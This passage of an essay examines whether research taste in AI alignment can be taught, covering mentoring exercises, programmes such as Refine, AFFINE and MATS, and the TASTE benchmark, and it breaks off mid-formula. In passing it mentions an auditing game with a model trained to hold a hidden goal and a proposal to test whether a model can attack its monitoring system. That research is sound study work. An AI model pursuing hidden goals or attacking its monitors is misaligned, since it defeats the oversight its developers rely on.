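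*You can't skip exploration* (Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes the number of experiments people run from how informative those experiments are. Engineering fluency increases the number, while taste helps a researcher choose the informative ones. Sourbut thinks general habits such as open-mindedness carry over between fields, but that people have to learn the taste for a particular field by experimenting in it. On this view, somebody who arrives at ARENA with a doctorate in neuroscience would still need experience with language models.

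Some newcomers put off getting that experience. In January 2023, alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* after talking to many people new to the field. They had typically read a few machine-learning papers and a larger number of forum posts, and were trying to combine several recent ideas into an ambitious project. Chan warned that someone could spend months planning such a project before discovering that its components didn't work as well as expected.

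Chan had made the mistake himself. Around the start of 2017, he spent a month on language-processing networks with a tree-like structure, because it seemed obvious that language was shaped like a tree. He spent most of that time on software implementation details instead of new experiments. He later thought that he would have learned much sooner that the idea was wrong if he had tried a few small artificial tasks. A more fluent engineer might also have finished the implementation in days. Fluency probably helps taste most directly in this way, by letting researchers test ideas quickly and find out sooner which ones are bad.

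Toy tasks have limits, however. Another researcher, Scott Emmons, replied that results on toy examples aren't enough, and Chan added this to the post.

Chan used "touching reality" to mean checking a belief, usually with an experiment but sometimes by proving theorems about it. He said that writing code doesn't count by itself, because the researcher has to get concrete feedback on her ideas. Most of ARENA's core exercises don't count, because their tests check the learner's code and not her ideas. A capstone would count if she used it to test something she believed.

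Chan also described the opposite mistake. Some researchers trust only experimental results and give up on explaining why anything happens. They make small improvements by near-blind search and end up working on whatever is popular. In 2023 he thought this was much rarer in the alignment community than untested planning. By December 2024 the community had become far more empirical, and although he still believed the post's main idea, he no longer actively recommended it. People who apply for a programming course today may need the warning about blind search more than the one about untested planning.

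### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied more generally when experience leads to good judgement. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree but found that they agreed most of the time.

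Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would go, and acted on it if they saw no problem. They could do this because they had learned from years of fighting fires to recognise what kind of situation they were in. Kahneman's formative experience was as a young army psychologist, assessing candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do, and he felt just as sure about new candidates even after the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

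Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment must provide regular cues, which are observable signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander has both, since buildings often show signs that they are about to collapse. Someone predicting share prices lacks the regular cues, however long she practises. In a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

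Experiment design meets these conditions fairly well. A researcher who reruns her code on the same model usually gets much the same result, and if a comparison was faulty, she often finds out within days. But the feedback isn't always clear. The team that traced the GPT-2 small circuit could easily have accepted the misleading result from its first comparison set.

Choosing problems in alignment meets these conditions much less well. With enough projects, a researcher can probably learn to recognise signs that she will make progress, such as clean data or an easy first test. It is harder to learn which signs show that a problem matters for the safety of future AI systems, because nobody has seen those systems. The signs she learns may also go out of date. Sourbut compares taste to capital that loses value over time, very quickly in a field like AI. Several kinds of interpretability research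 that looked promising a few years ago are now on Nanda's list of fads.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't stop a researcher from learning. Kahneman and Klein note that skilled poker players learn to recognise good bets even though luck plays a large part in the game. Choosing research problems may be similar, but a researcher with three-month projects sees only four results a year, while a poker player sees the results of many bets in an evening.

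Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Something similar could happen to a researcher who chooses a fashionable problem. Her colleagues cite her work and offer her jobs, and she concludes that she is good at choosing problems, though their response may show only that she shares their taste.

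She can't tell from her own confidence which has happened. Kahneman and Klein found no feeling that distinguishes a sound intuition from a mistaken one. For decisions like this they favour more deliberate methods, such as Klein's "premortem". Before starting a project, team members imagine that it has been a disaster, and each writes down reasons for the failure. A course could easily do this with capstone plans, although the exercise would be better at exposing flaws in a plan than at showing which problem matters most.

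Kahneman and Klein also found that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. This casts some doubt on Nanda's view that getting better at one kind of research decision often helps with the rest. His view is plausible because the same knowledge of models and methods is useful for many decisions. That knowledge should help a researcher judge whether a project is feasible, but not whether a feasible project is important. She could become excellent at experiments without getting much better at judging importance.

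Some areas of alignment offer better feedback than others. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that research is easier to evaluate when people can use experiments or formal methods. Researchers in those areas should be able to develop sound judgement sooner. Choosing an area only because its results come quickly would be streetlighting, but Carlsmith also favours these areas because progress there could help people safely automate the rest of alignment research.

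### Did it work, and did it matter?

Nanda doesn't expect beginners to be good at choosing problems. He tells them to ignore taste for now and to "cheat" by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for an idea. He also thinks people learn to do research much more from projects than from exercises. On his account, beginners have good reason to take a short course and follow it with small projects, but no reason to expect the course to teach them which problems to choose.

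Borrowing problems is sensible, because a beginner who pursues her own idea may lose weeks to a hopeless one. But when she works on a borrowed problem, she finds out how well somebody else chose. In the month of mini-projects described above, the people whose papers she extended might have chosen most of the five problems.

When she does choose for herself, the result may still teach her the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein describe attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, when people guess the final grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most predict grades about as impressive as the early reading, even though the two are only weakly related. A researcher who wonders whether she chose a good problem can make the same mistake by judging whether the project went well. The imaginary participant who studied how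 GPT-2 small closes brackets had a finding she could defend by Friday, so she would probably remember the problem as a good one.

In terms of *V* × *p*, running experiments is an excellent way to learn about *p*, the chance of progress. After 50 small projects, a researcher might estimate *p* quite accurately. But if she has learned nothing comparable about *V*, the value of that progress, her experience will steer her towards problems with a high *p*, and she could end up streetlighting.

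Some experiments do provide information about *V*. For example, when Nanda's team compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, they learned something about which line of research deserved more effort. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how the team had moved from reverse-engineering models to more practical research like this. They now start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a proxy task, a related test they can run on today's models.

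One of Nanda's favourite examples is an auditing game. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it, some with interpretability techniques and some without. Teams that used interpretability came first and third, and a team that didn't came second, so he considers the result somewhat ambiguous. But a beginner who tried a technique in a game like this would learn within days whether it helped with something resembling safety work. She couldn't learn that by studying the bracket-closing circuit, even if the project went well.

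Proxy tasks have their own problems. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's approach, warns that the harder researchers work to do well on a proxy task, the more likely the task is to diverge from their actual goal. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the post that introduced the approach, argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

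The commenter's objection matters more for an established scientist with an unusual idea than for someone in her first month of projects. For a beginner, using a good proxy task is clearly better than asking only whether the experiment worked. But someone still has to decide which proxy tasks resemble the real dangers closely enough to be worth using. That decision requires strategic taste, and it may take years to find out whether it was right.

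## What have programmes done to teach the choice of problems directly?

Projects give slow feedback on the choice of problems, so several researchers have designed exercises that give it sooner. Since 2022, at least three programmes have also tried to get newcomers to think about the whole alignment problem before they choose a part of it to work on.

### Borrowing a mentor's judgement

Anyone with a willing mentor can do the first exercise in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises*. The learner lists research ideas, the mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss any ratings the learner still disagrees with after thinking them over. Olah accepts that a rating is less reliable than the result of a project, but it takes minutes instead of months. A learner who showed a mentor ten ideas a month would get 120 ratings a year, compared with four results from three-month projects.

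Nanda advises learners to predict a mentor's answer before they hear it. Suppose the imaginary ARENA participant who studied bracket-closing now wants to trace circuits for three other punctuation tasks. She rates the idea 8 and expects her mentor to do the same, but he rates it 3 because tracing more small circuits wouldn't change what anyone does. Because she wrote down her 8, she can see where her judgement differs from his. Without that record, she might have found his reasons obvious and forgotten that she had thought differently.

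John Wentworth's trainees at MATS practised something similar. Garrett, Chu and Johannes, in *How (not) to choose a research project*, describe a workshop where people presented ideas to Wentworth and the others tried to predict his feedback. Later, when the three could think of no more rules for choosing projects, Chu put on a hat like Wentworth's, pretended to be him, and came up with five more within minutes. She had apparently learned more from him than she could recall when thinking as herself.

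The same group found that a mentor's approval can be misleading. Their first idea was to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise definitions, hoping it would also work for concepts like agency. Wentworth said it was "the best he's heard yet", which excited them, but they soon decided the project was silly. They explained that Wentworth had praised it because it was among the first projects in the cohort he had looked at, and the others were even worse. They might have learned more from a score out of 10 with reasons than from a comparison with ideas they hadn't seen.

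Olah's other exercises depend less on one person's opinion. A researcher who thinks up tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries will eventually see other people publish some of them, and can compare their results with what she expected. She can interview colleagues about how they choose problems, or read the history of science to learn why some scientists pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. Olah also suggests asking where one's own research community has been wrong in the past few years, and making the best case for a neighbouring community with different taste. He recommends that people who have become too attached to one direction take a week or two every year or two to list the alternatives and ask what they would choose if they were starting again.

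Olah believes that doing some of these exercises improved his taste and occasionally helped people he mentored or managed. He calls himself "hardly an expert", and his evidence is personal experience. The exercises take so little effort that a course could reasonably try them anyway.

### Finding out what makes alignment hard

A learner also needs to understand the problem well enough to have ideas worth rating. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo wrote *Alignment research exercises*, a list of a few dozen questions for people who have already taken an introductory course. He gave each question one to three stars for difficulty, although he hadn't tried them all. They range from textbook machine learning to open research problems:

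- One star: researchers once bred insects from the smallest groups to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their own breeding. Predict what happened.
- Two stars: choose a trait that researchers can detect inside a neural network. Design an experiment to find out whether training against the trait removes it or only makes it harder to detect.
- Three stars: propose a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

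Ngo chose all the questions, so answering them is mostly practice in reasoning about alignment. But he also included what he calls a meta-exercise, which bears on problem choice. He was unsure how valuable some of the questions were, and told readers to keep asking "is this actually useful?" as they worked. ARENA could add that question to any notebook with almost no extra work.

When a reader suggested an exercise on investigating the neurons of an unfamiliar kind of network, Ngo liked the direction but thought the task was so broad that people wouldn't know where to begin or how much progress they were making. Teachers of open-ended research often face this difficulty, because learners find it harder to judge their progress when more decisions are left to them.

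The builder-breaker exercise is more open-ended. The learner proposes a way to avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI, looks for a flaw that would make it fail, and then tries to repair it. Its designer wanted a substitute for the feedback that scientists get when their ideas fail in the laboratory, since nobody can yet experiment on the AI systems in question. One round might go like this:

1. **Proposal.** Instead of an AI agent that acts in the world, a developer builds an "oracle", which only makes predictions. It would be useful and commercially valuable, and because it isn't an agent it would have no reason to act against people.
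2. **Flaw.** Six months later, a less careful developer builds an agent, which causes a catastrophe. The oracle was safe, but nobody had a plan for using it to prevent this.
3. **Repair.** The first developer trains the oracle to predict whether a research programme would have catastrophic consequences, and to judge which plans would persuade the people running it to stop.

The learner then attacks the weakest part of the new version. She might object that the rival developer has little reason to believe a competitor's oracle. If she can save the proposal only by adding one unlikely condition after another, she should abandon it and start again.

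The exercise works only if she believes in her proposals and looks for flaws that would defeat them, since she learns little from listing minor worries. She also needs other people to criticise her proposals, because anyone can invent a plan that they can't see how to break. After enough rounds, she should notice that very different proposals fail for similar reasons. Those recurring flaws are good candidates for problems with a high *V*, the value of making progress.

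The exercise gives the learner some practice in judging importance, which she wouldn't get from a coding notebook. But she and her critics decide which flaws are fatal, and no experiment corrects them. Two people with different expectations about AI could both do the exercise carefully and list different problems as important.

### Choosing a project from the top or the bottom

Perez discussed choosing projects in an interview with Henry Sleight, who was working with him on a fellowship, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Sometimes Perez starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. At other times he starts with an interesting experimental result and works out later what it might be useful for. He often combines the two. For example, his team decided to work on making models resistant to deliberate attacks because they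 thought the problem urgent, then used early experiments to guide their choice of method.

Before committing to a project, Perez often writes two pages on the problem, his reasons for working on it, a possible solution and the first experiments. He sends them to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to people who know the experimental details. He finds that the most relevant criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it fully succeeded. A newcomer could get this kind of criticism in her first week, before writing any code.

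Perez is wary of projects whose first experiment takes a month to set up, though he makes exceptions for very good ideas and thinks RLHF may have been one. He is also wary of projects that make some progress but never quite work. He finds it easier to leave such a project if he has a better one in mind. While contractors were slowly writing test questions for one of his side projects, he spent a weekend getting a language model to write them instead. He soon had hundreds of tests, which made it easy to drop his main project.

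He is more cautious about junior researchers, who he thinks will probably do less well working purely from the bottom up unless a mentor supplies a good direction or checks theirs. He advises them not to split their time between projects, but says they can keep asking people which other directions look promising, write two pages on one of them, and pause for a week to test it. He also thinks many newcomers spend too long reading criticism of every possible direction and would do better to try something plausible.

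One reader objected that Perez was a poor example to follow because he began with whatever seemed quick and easy and paid attention to what other people were talking about. The reader thought this would reliably produce publications but almost nothing that others wouldn't have done anyway, which is the charge of streetlighting again. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing research agendas are promising but short of people, so one quick, capable team might double the good work on an agenda. He agreed that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor should choose differently.

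His method therefore helps most with *p*, the chance of progress, and with the effort needed to find out. A learner still has to decide which agendas deserve more work, or whose opinion on this to trust. Checklists have the same limit. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists rules from Dane Sherburn, a MATS alumnus. He first checks whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of catastrophe. He also checks whether he can explain the question in a few sentences and whether any possible result would change his mind. A newcomer can apply these last two checks fairly well, but a story may seem believable to her only because she doesn't know enough to doubt it.

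### Refine and the search for new agendas

Refine was the most ambitious attempt to produce people who choose their own problems. Conjecture, an alignment company, ran it from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Its founder, Adam Shimi, wanted new conceptual researchers, who work on how to understand the alignment problem itself, and he wanted their research agendas to be radically different from the existing ones.

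In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's view of the problem, and then struggle to imagine a very different approach. Refine replaced specialist mentors with a generalist, Shimi himself, who would try to find both value and faults in almost any idea.

The five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly developed an idea, discussed its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and either took it further or wrote it up and moved on. Conjecture also arranged for five established researchers, including Wentworth, to assess at least some of the work.

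In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 against its original aim, based on the results a few weeks after it ended. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but neither idea was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

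He gave three main reasons. First, Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (a community interested in improving human reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI), so the applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. Second, the selectors could have looked harder for people who already had everything an independent researcher needs, such as plenty of ideas and the ability to cope with uncertain work, because each of the five lacked something. Third, the programme should have helped participants build a detailed understanding of the problem much earlier, with more explicit exercises, harder criticism of their ideas and a quick survey of current research.

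Even so, all five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and met many people in the field. Several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already worked in the field and other researchers' feedback was negative.

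With only five participants, the score says little about how well the method works. If each had an independent probability *q* of developing a radically new agenda, the chance that none would do so is

(1 − *q*)⁵.

With *q* = 20%, this is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A programme that gave one participant in five a radically new agenda would be remarkably successful, yet about a third of its cohorts of five would produce no such agenda.

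Refine was also testing whether participants could produce new agendas, which is narrower than good problem choice. A participant who studied the existing agendas, correctly identified the best one and joined it would have counted as a failure, despite showing excellent strategic taste. A new agenda might have counted as a success even if it was worthless, at least until the outside researchers read it.

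Conjecture didn't plan a second cohort. Shimi thought that doing it properly would take more effort, that MATS was already expanding conceptual research, and that his own research on how to tackle alignment was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it left the hardest question, what needs doing to solve alignment, to the next generation.

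### Mapping the problem before reading about it

Before they chose their first project, Wentworth's three trainees had tried another way of finding a problem. Working alone, each wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and drew arrows to the problems that make it hard, then to the problems that make those hard, and so on. They then merged their trees and looked for problems that appeared in many branches, which led them to their search for precise definitions.

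Garrett and colleagues deliberately avoided reading other people's proposals before drawing their tree, so that they wouldn't be too influenced by them. Afterwards, they thought it would be best to draw one tree before reading and another after, since experienced researchers already know where people get stuck. They also gave up looking for the single most important problem, and thought it better to find several very important ones and choose whichever they had a clever way to study.

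Their second project, a new version of information theory, ended when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, asked for a concrete example of how it would help and they didn't have one. The third was an experiment on how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights. They remained keen to try it, although one reader doubted that they could recognise which changes made a model more like an agent. In three weeks they had considered three problems and rejected two, which is far more practice at choosing problems than an ordinary project provides.

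The Alignment Mapping Program turned this kind of exercise into an eight-week course. Ånestrand, Hallgren and Utilop describe it in *The Alignment Mapping Program* (2025) as a bridge between introductory courses and programmes such as MATS. In the first week, participants listed the risks from misaligned AI and arranged them into a visual map of problems and subproblems. They then picked the most critical subproblems, sketched solutions and looked for ways the solutions might fail. In the third week, they used the maps to decide where they could contribute.

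In weeks four to seven, participants read the work of researchers such as Paul Christiano and Chris Olah and compared each one's view of alignment with their own maps. They were meant to build "shoulder mentors", simple mental models of how a particular researcher would approach a problem. Chu's impression of Wentworth was one of these, but the course had participants build several so that they could compare them. In the last week, participants planned research projects and worked out what skills they would need.

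About 25 people joined the 2024 pilot, in four online groups and one that met in Gothenburg, Sweden. Feedback on the first three weeks was very positive, but about 30% of participants then dropped out. Some participants' comments suggest why. One thought studying two researchers would be better than studying four. Another thought newcomers' beliefs were too undeveloped for them to keep using their first map for the rest of the course. Participants also found the reading heavy and some exercises vague, and one was sometimes unsure whether their homework was good enough.

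Ånestrand and colleagues planned to cut the reading to two or three hours a week, provide examples of good maps and study fewer researchers. They were also considering a five-week version. The examples should help people who feel lost, though they might also make the maps less independent.

Three of the five survey respondents thought the course should be a core part of every AI safety researcher's path. That is encouraging, but only about a fifth of those who joined answered the survey, and people who had dropped out were probably less likely to answer. The published results also don't show whether anyone later chose a different problem because of their map.

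### A month with no required output

AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory held in 2026, tried to remove the pressure to finish something. Its organisers, like Wentworth, believe that the demand for visible results steers newcomers towards tractable problems, but they are more hopeful than Wentworth about training people. They also argue that AI progress makes finding the right questions a more valuable skill.

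According to AFFINE, most of the thirty participants had a substantial scientific or technical background. They heard talks from mentors and could ask for individual guidance, but learned mostly from one another. In an app, participants could mark topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session with them. The organisers reasoned that good mentors are scarce and that people who follow one mentor closely get less practice in setting their own direction. They also thought that explaining an idea often makes a person rethink it.

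The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on their output or on how many concepts they learned, but participants still tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and to do well at that. The organisers warned anyone planning something similar that participants "will not believe you". The participants' habit was sensible, because they had spent years in universities and competitive jobs, where people usually are judged.

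The organisers eventually told participants that they wanted ambitious theory, not empirical work or problems on which anyone could make much progress in a month. They believe this worked, citing as evidence that participants kept filling whiteboards when they might have been reading or writing papers, but they admit that they can't measure how freely people were thinking.

This solution also took some choice away from participants. A participant who thought hard about alignment for two weeks might have concluded that the most important next step was an experiment, but the seminar discouraged experiments. AFFINE may have protected participants from streetlighting without giving them much practice at choosing between theory and other kinds of work.

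On average, participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8.0 and on their mental state at 8.1. A month later they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and had followed through on most of the plans they had made there. The organisers were proud of these figures but warned that they would be fooling themselves if they dwelt on them for too long. ARENA gets similar scores for a course with almost the opposite design, so high ratings can't show which course teaches problem choice better.

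AFFINE's organisers want any future seminar to have a clearer purpose from the start, begin with the hardest problems, and give each participant a mentor to contact for open-ended guidance. They also plan to schedule fewer activities and hold workshops on skills such as builder-breaker. They were planning a second seminar for as early as the end of 2026, and a fellowship for people who want to think for longer. Several participants who worked in governance or public communication said AFFINE had been much more useful to them than events in their own field, so the organisers now want to include such people deliberately.

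### Theory of impact in coding courses

Coding courses spend much less time on these questions. The closest ARENA comes to practising the choice of problems is the threat modelling in its evaluations week. A participant worried about fraud, for instance, might work out which steps of a scam a criminal couldn't manage without the model, then write questions about those steps.

This is top-down work in Perez's sense, because the participant starts with a danger rather than a tool. But the course already requires her to write an evaluation. She doesn't have to ask whether preventing fraud, or writing evaluations at all, is the best use of her next year.

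Agarwal's *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* lists exercises on theory of impact and safety strategy under skills that often get neglected. A theory of impact is the chain of events by which a project is supposed to make people safer. For the bracket-closing project, a participant might write down four steps in that chain and guess how likely each is if the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
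| She finds the circuit that closes brackets in GPT-2 small | 90% |
| The same method explains a dangerous behaviour in a much larger model | 5% |
| The explanation lets a developer detect that behaviour reliably | 30% |
| The developer acts on the warning | 50% |

Multiplying the guesses gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.7%. The numbers are invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but writing them down helps her see that the second step matters far more than the first. Being certain to find the circuit would raise the total only to 0.75%, while doubling the chance of the second step would double it. She might therefore decide to try the method on a larger model straight away.

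An exercise like this would take an afternoon and could come just before participants choose their capstones. Strategy readings, like those at the Finnish bootcamp, give participants other people's arguments for a research direction, but writing out the chain for their own projects makes them find the weak steps themselves.

### Who chooses the problem at MATS

How MATS teaches the choice of problems depends on the mentor. Applicants choose among streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. According to MATS, the rules varied widely between streams in the autumn 2026 programme.

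| Stream | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign the direction and leave fellows considerable tactical freedom |
| Scheming by AI models | The mentors set the high-level direction |
| Physical defences against engineered pathogens | The mentors offer a short list and discuss it with each fellow |
| Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow agree on a project that fits the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences |
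| Anthropic | Mentors pitch projects, fellows can pitch their own, and fellows then state their preferences |
| AI for biosecurity | The fellow chooses, if the mentor agrees that the project is useful and feasible |

In the cybersecurity stream, fellows practise tactical taste while mentors supply the strategic taste. The last stream in the table gives fellows the most room to practise both kinds of taste. MATS fellows can therefore finish the same programme with very different amounts of practice at choosing problems. Counting their papers or jobs wouldn't show this difference.

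The Anthropic stream has an especially useful way of letting fellows test projects before they choose. In summer 2026, when MATS expected 120 fellows and 100 mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations were to pitch projects at the start. Fellows would then have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. They could hear why experienced researchers thought each problem mattered, compare the arguments and run a first experiment. But the pitches would cover only problems that someone present wanted to work on, and a week is more likely to show a fellow which project is feasible than which is important.

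Fellows also have to defend their choice in writing. In the winter 2023–24 programme, each of the 63 participants wrote a research plan with a threat model, a theory of change (similar to a theory of impact) and a list of planned work. Ten former participants graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the threat model and 40 for each of the other parts. The median total was 76 out of 100. MATS (2026) says that mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of fellows' work decide who continues into a funded extension of six to twelve months. Fellows are expected to work much more independently during the extension. About three-quarters continue.

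Writing a research plan requires a fellow to explain why her project matters while she can still change it. But she writes it halfway through the programme, by which time her mentor has often shaped or assigned the project, so she may only be practising defending someone else's choice. The graders also judged the quality of the written argument, and a clever fellow can argue persuasively for a poor problem.

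The same winter programme included seven weekly discussions on strategy, one of them about how to prioritise AI safety research. The median participant attended four. Just over half wanted fewer discussions, and another 6% wanted many fewer. Some found them too basic, and one said it became much harder to spare half a day as project deadlines approached. MATS decided to make future discussions voluntary and hold more of them early on. Even then, fellows would be discussing which research to prioritise after they had joined a mentor's stream.

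After that winter, the MATS organisers judged that interpretability had taken up too much of the programme and planned to favour evaluations, control and scalable oversight when choosing mentors. A decision like this probably changes what new researchers work on more than any exercise does, but it doesn't make them better at choosing problems.

### Copying a mentor's mistakes

Most of these methods rely on a mentor at some point. A learner who gets very good at predicting her mentor's ratings will also predict those he gets wrong, and if she adopts his judgement, she will adopt his errors too.

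Two of the researchers whose replies Olah added to *Research Taste Exercises* thought this was a serious danger. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to advisers at all, though he admitted that this applied to his own advice too. He argued that established researchers have their own agendas and that graduate school is the one place where people can fail as often as they need to.

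Olah thought there was a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias. Suppose, for example, that mentors approve 100 ideas and reject 1,000, and that 10 of the approved ideas and 20 of the rejected ones turn out to be excellent.

| Mentors' verdict | Ideas | Excellent ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 10 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 20 |

If students pursued all of the ideas, two-thirds of the excellent work would come from ones their mentors had rejected. Many successful researchers would correctly remember that their mentors were wrong. The 980 people who ignored their mentors and failed would be less likely to give advice later. Yet an approved idea was five times as likely to be excellent as a rejected one, so a student with time for only one project would have done better to listen to their mentor.

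If every student in this example pursued only the ideas their mentor approved, the field would miss 20 of the 30 excellent ones. This supports Shimi's wish for a few people with very different approaches, even though most individuals are more likely to succeed by following a mentor. Olah similarly thought that many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

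Mentors in alignment may be excellent at choosing experiments, but they too have had little feedback on which problems matter. Learners therefore have more reason to copy a mentor's choice of experiments than their choice of problems.

Asking several mentors helps if their mistakes differ, but not if they all learned the field from the same people. Olah's exercise of arguing for a neighbouring school's view and the mapping course's comparison of several researchers are both useful here. The learner can also ask mentors to explain their ratings. Her mentor might give an idea a 3 because a similar experiment has already failed, which she can check. If he rates it 3 because he doesn't find the area exciting, she has learned about his taste but has little reason to adopt it.

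Imitation can still be a good way to begin. By predicting Wentworth's feedback, his trainees learned objections they might have taken months to think of alone. Yet they dropped the project he had praised, after a book on probability theory and a conversation with another researcher had given them other views to compare with his.

### Why nobody knows yet whether it can be taught

These attempts have shown that newcomers can practise parts of problem choice within weeks. In three weeks, for example, Wentworth's trainees compared several ideas, stated how each was supposed to reduce risk, and abandoned one after hearing a good objection. It isn't known whether such practice leads people to choose better problems years later, because none of the organisers has compared participants' later choices with those of similar people who didn't take part.

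Selection makes these results, like ARENA's, hard to interpret. If AFFINE's participants do unusually original work in a few years, the seminar may have helped them, or it may have attracted people who would have done such work anyway. Refine's disappointing result is just as ambiguous, since Shimi blamed recruitment, selection and the programme's structure, and a different cohort or a better syllabus might have changed the outcome.

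Both evaluations also came too early for almost anyone to know whether a new direction was any good. Shimi counted Refine's results within weeks of its end, and AFFINE surveyed people after a month. Organisers could contact participants again after several years, but somebody would still have to judge the problems they had chosen. If the judges were the same mentors whose ratings the participants had learned to predict, a high score might mean only that the participants had learned to agree with them.

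## Can research taste be measured, and could a course be tested on it?

Measuring research taste requires an answer key. The answers can come from experienced researchers, who can judge a proposal within minutes, or from experiments, which take longer but can show that the researchers were wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses researchers' preferences to test how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, but people could take the same test.

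### How TASTE works

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows on a four-month programme at Anthropic. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, work backwards from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it. They added some questions of their own and discarded the weaker ones, leaving 45. Opus then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering and rewriting reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all. One proposal is to test whether a model can attack its monitoring system more successfully after seeing how that system behaves, for example how long it takes to respond.

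Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals. They came from MATS and Constellation, a research centre. The procedure had five steps:

1. Four researchers read the three proposals for a question alone and score each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a typical idea from a language model, 3 means one worthy of a MATS fellow, and 5 means one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rate their confidence as weak, medium or strong.
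2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discusses its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revises their own scores. The partners don't have to agree.
4. Baig and colleagues look for any two proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The one with the higher score becomes the right answer.
5. They check this answer against the scores of researchers who weren't in that discussion.

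This produced 166 pairs of proposals, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues in the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident preferences and 77% on the final 92 pairs, which also had the two-point gap.

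After discussion, agreement on strongly confident preferences rose from 59% to 68%, but it fell from 49% to 42% on medium-confidence ones and from 56% to 46% on weak ones. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging didn't. The samples are small, however, and the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons.

### Why the researchers disagreed

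Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and another 5% came from uncertainty about how far the proposals answered the question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

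In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces inside the model. She considered it a simple and necessary first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred a different idea. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

An experiment could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but it couldn't settle a disagreement about how much novelty should count. Almost a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or confusing text, which have little to do with taste. A course that taught people to read proposals more carefully could therefore raise their scores on a test like this without improving their choice of problems.

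### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two raters each identify it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

For raters who do at least as well as chance, this gives

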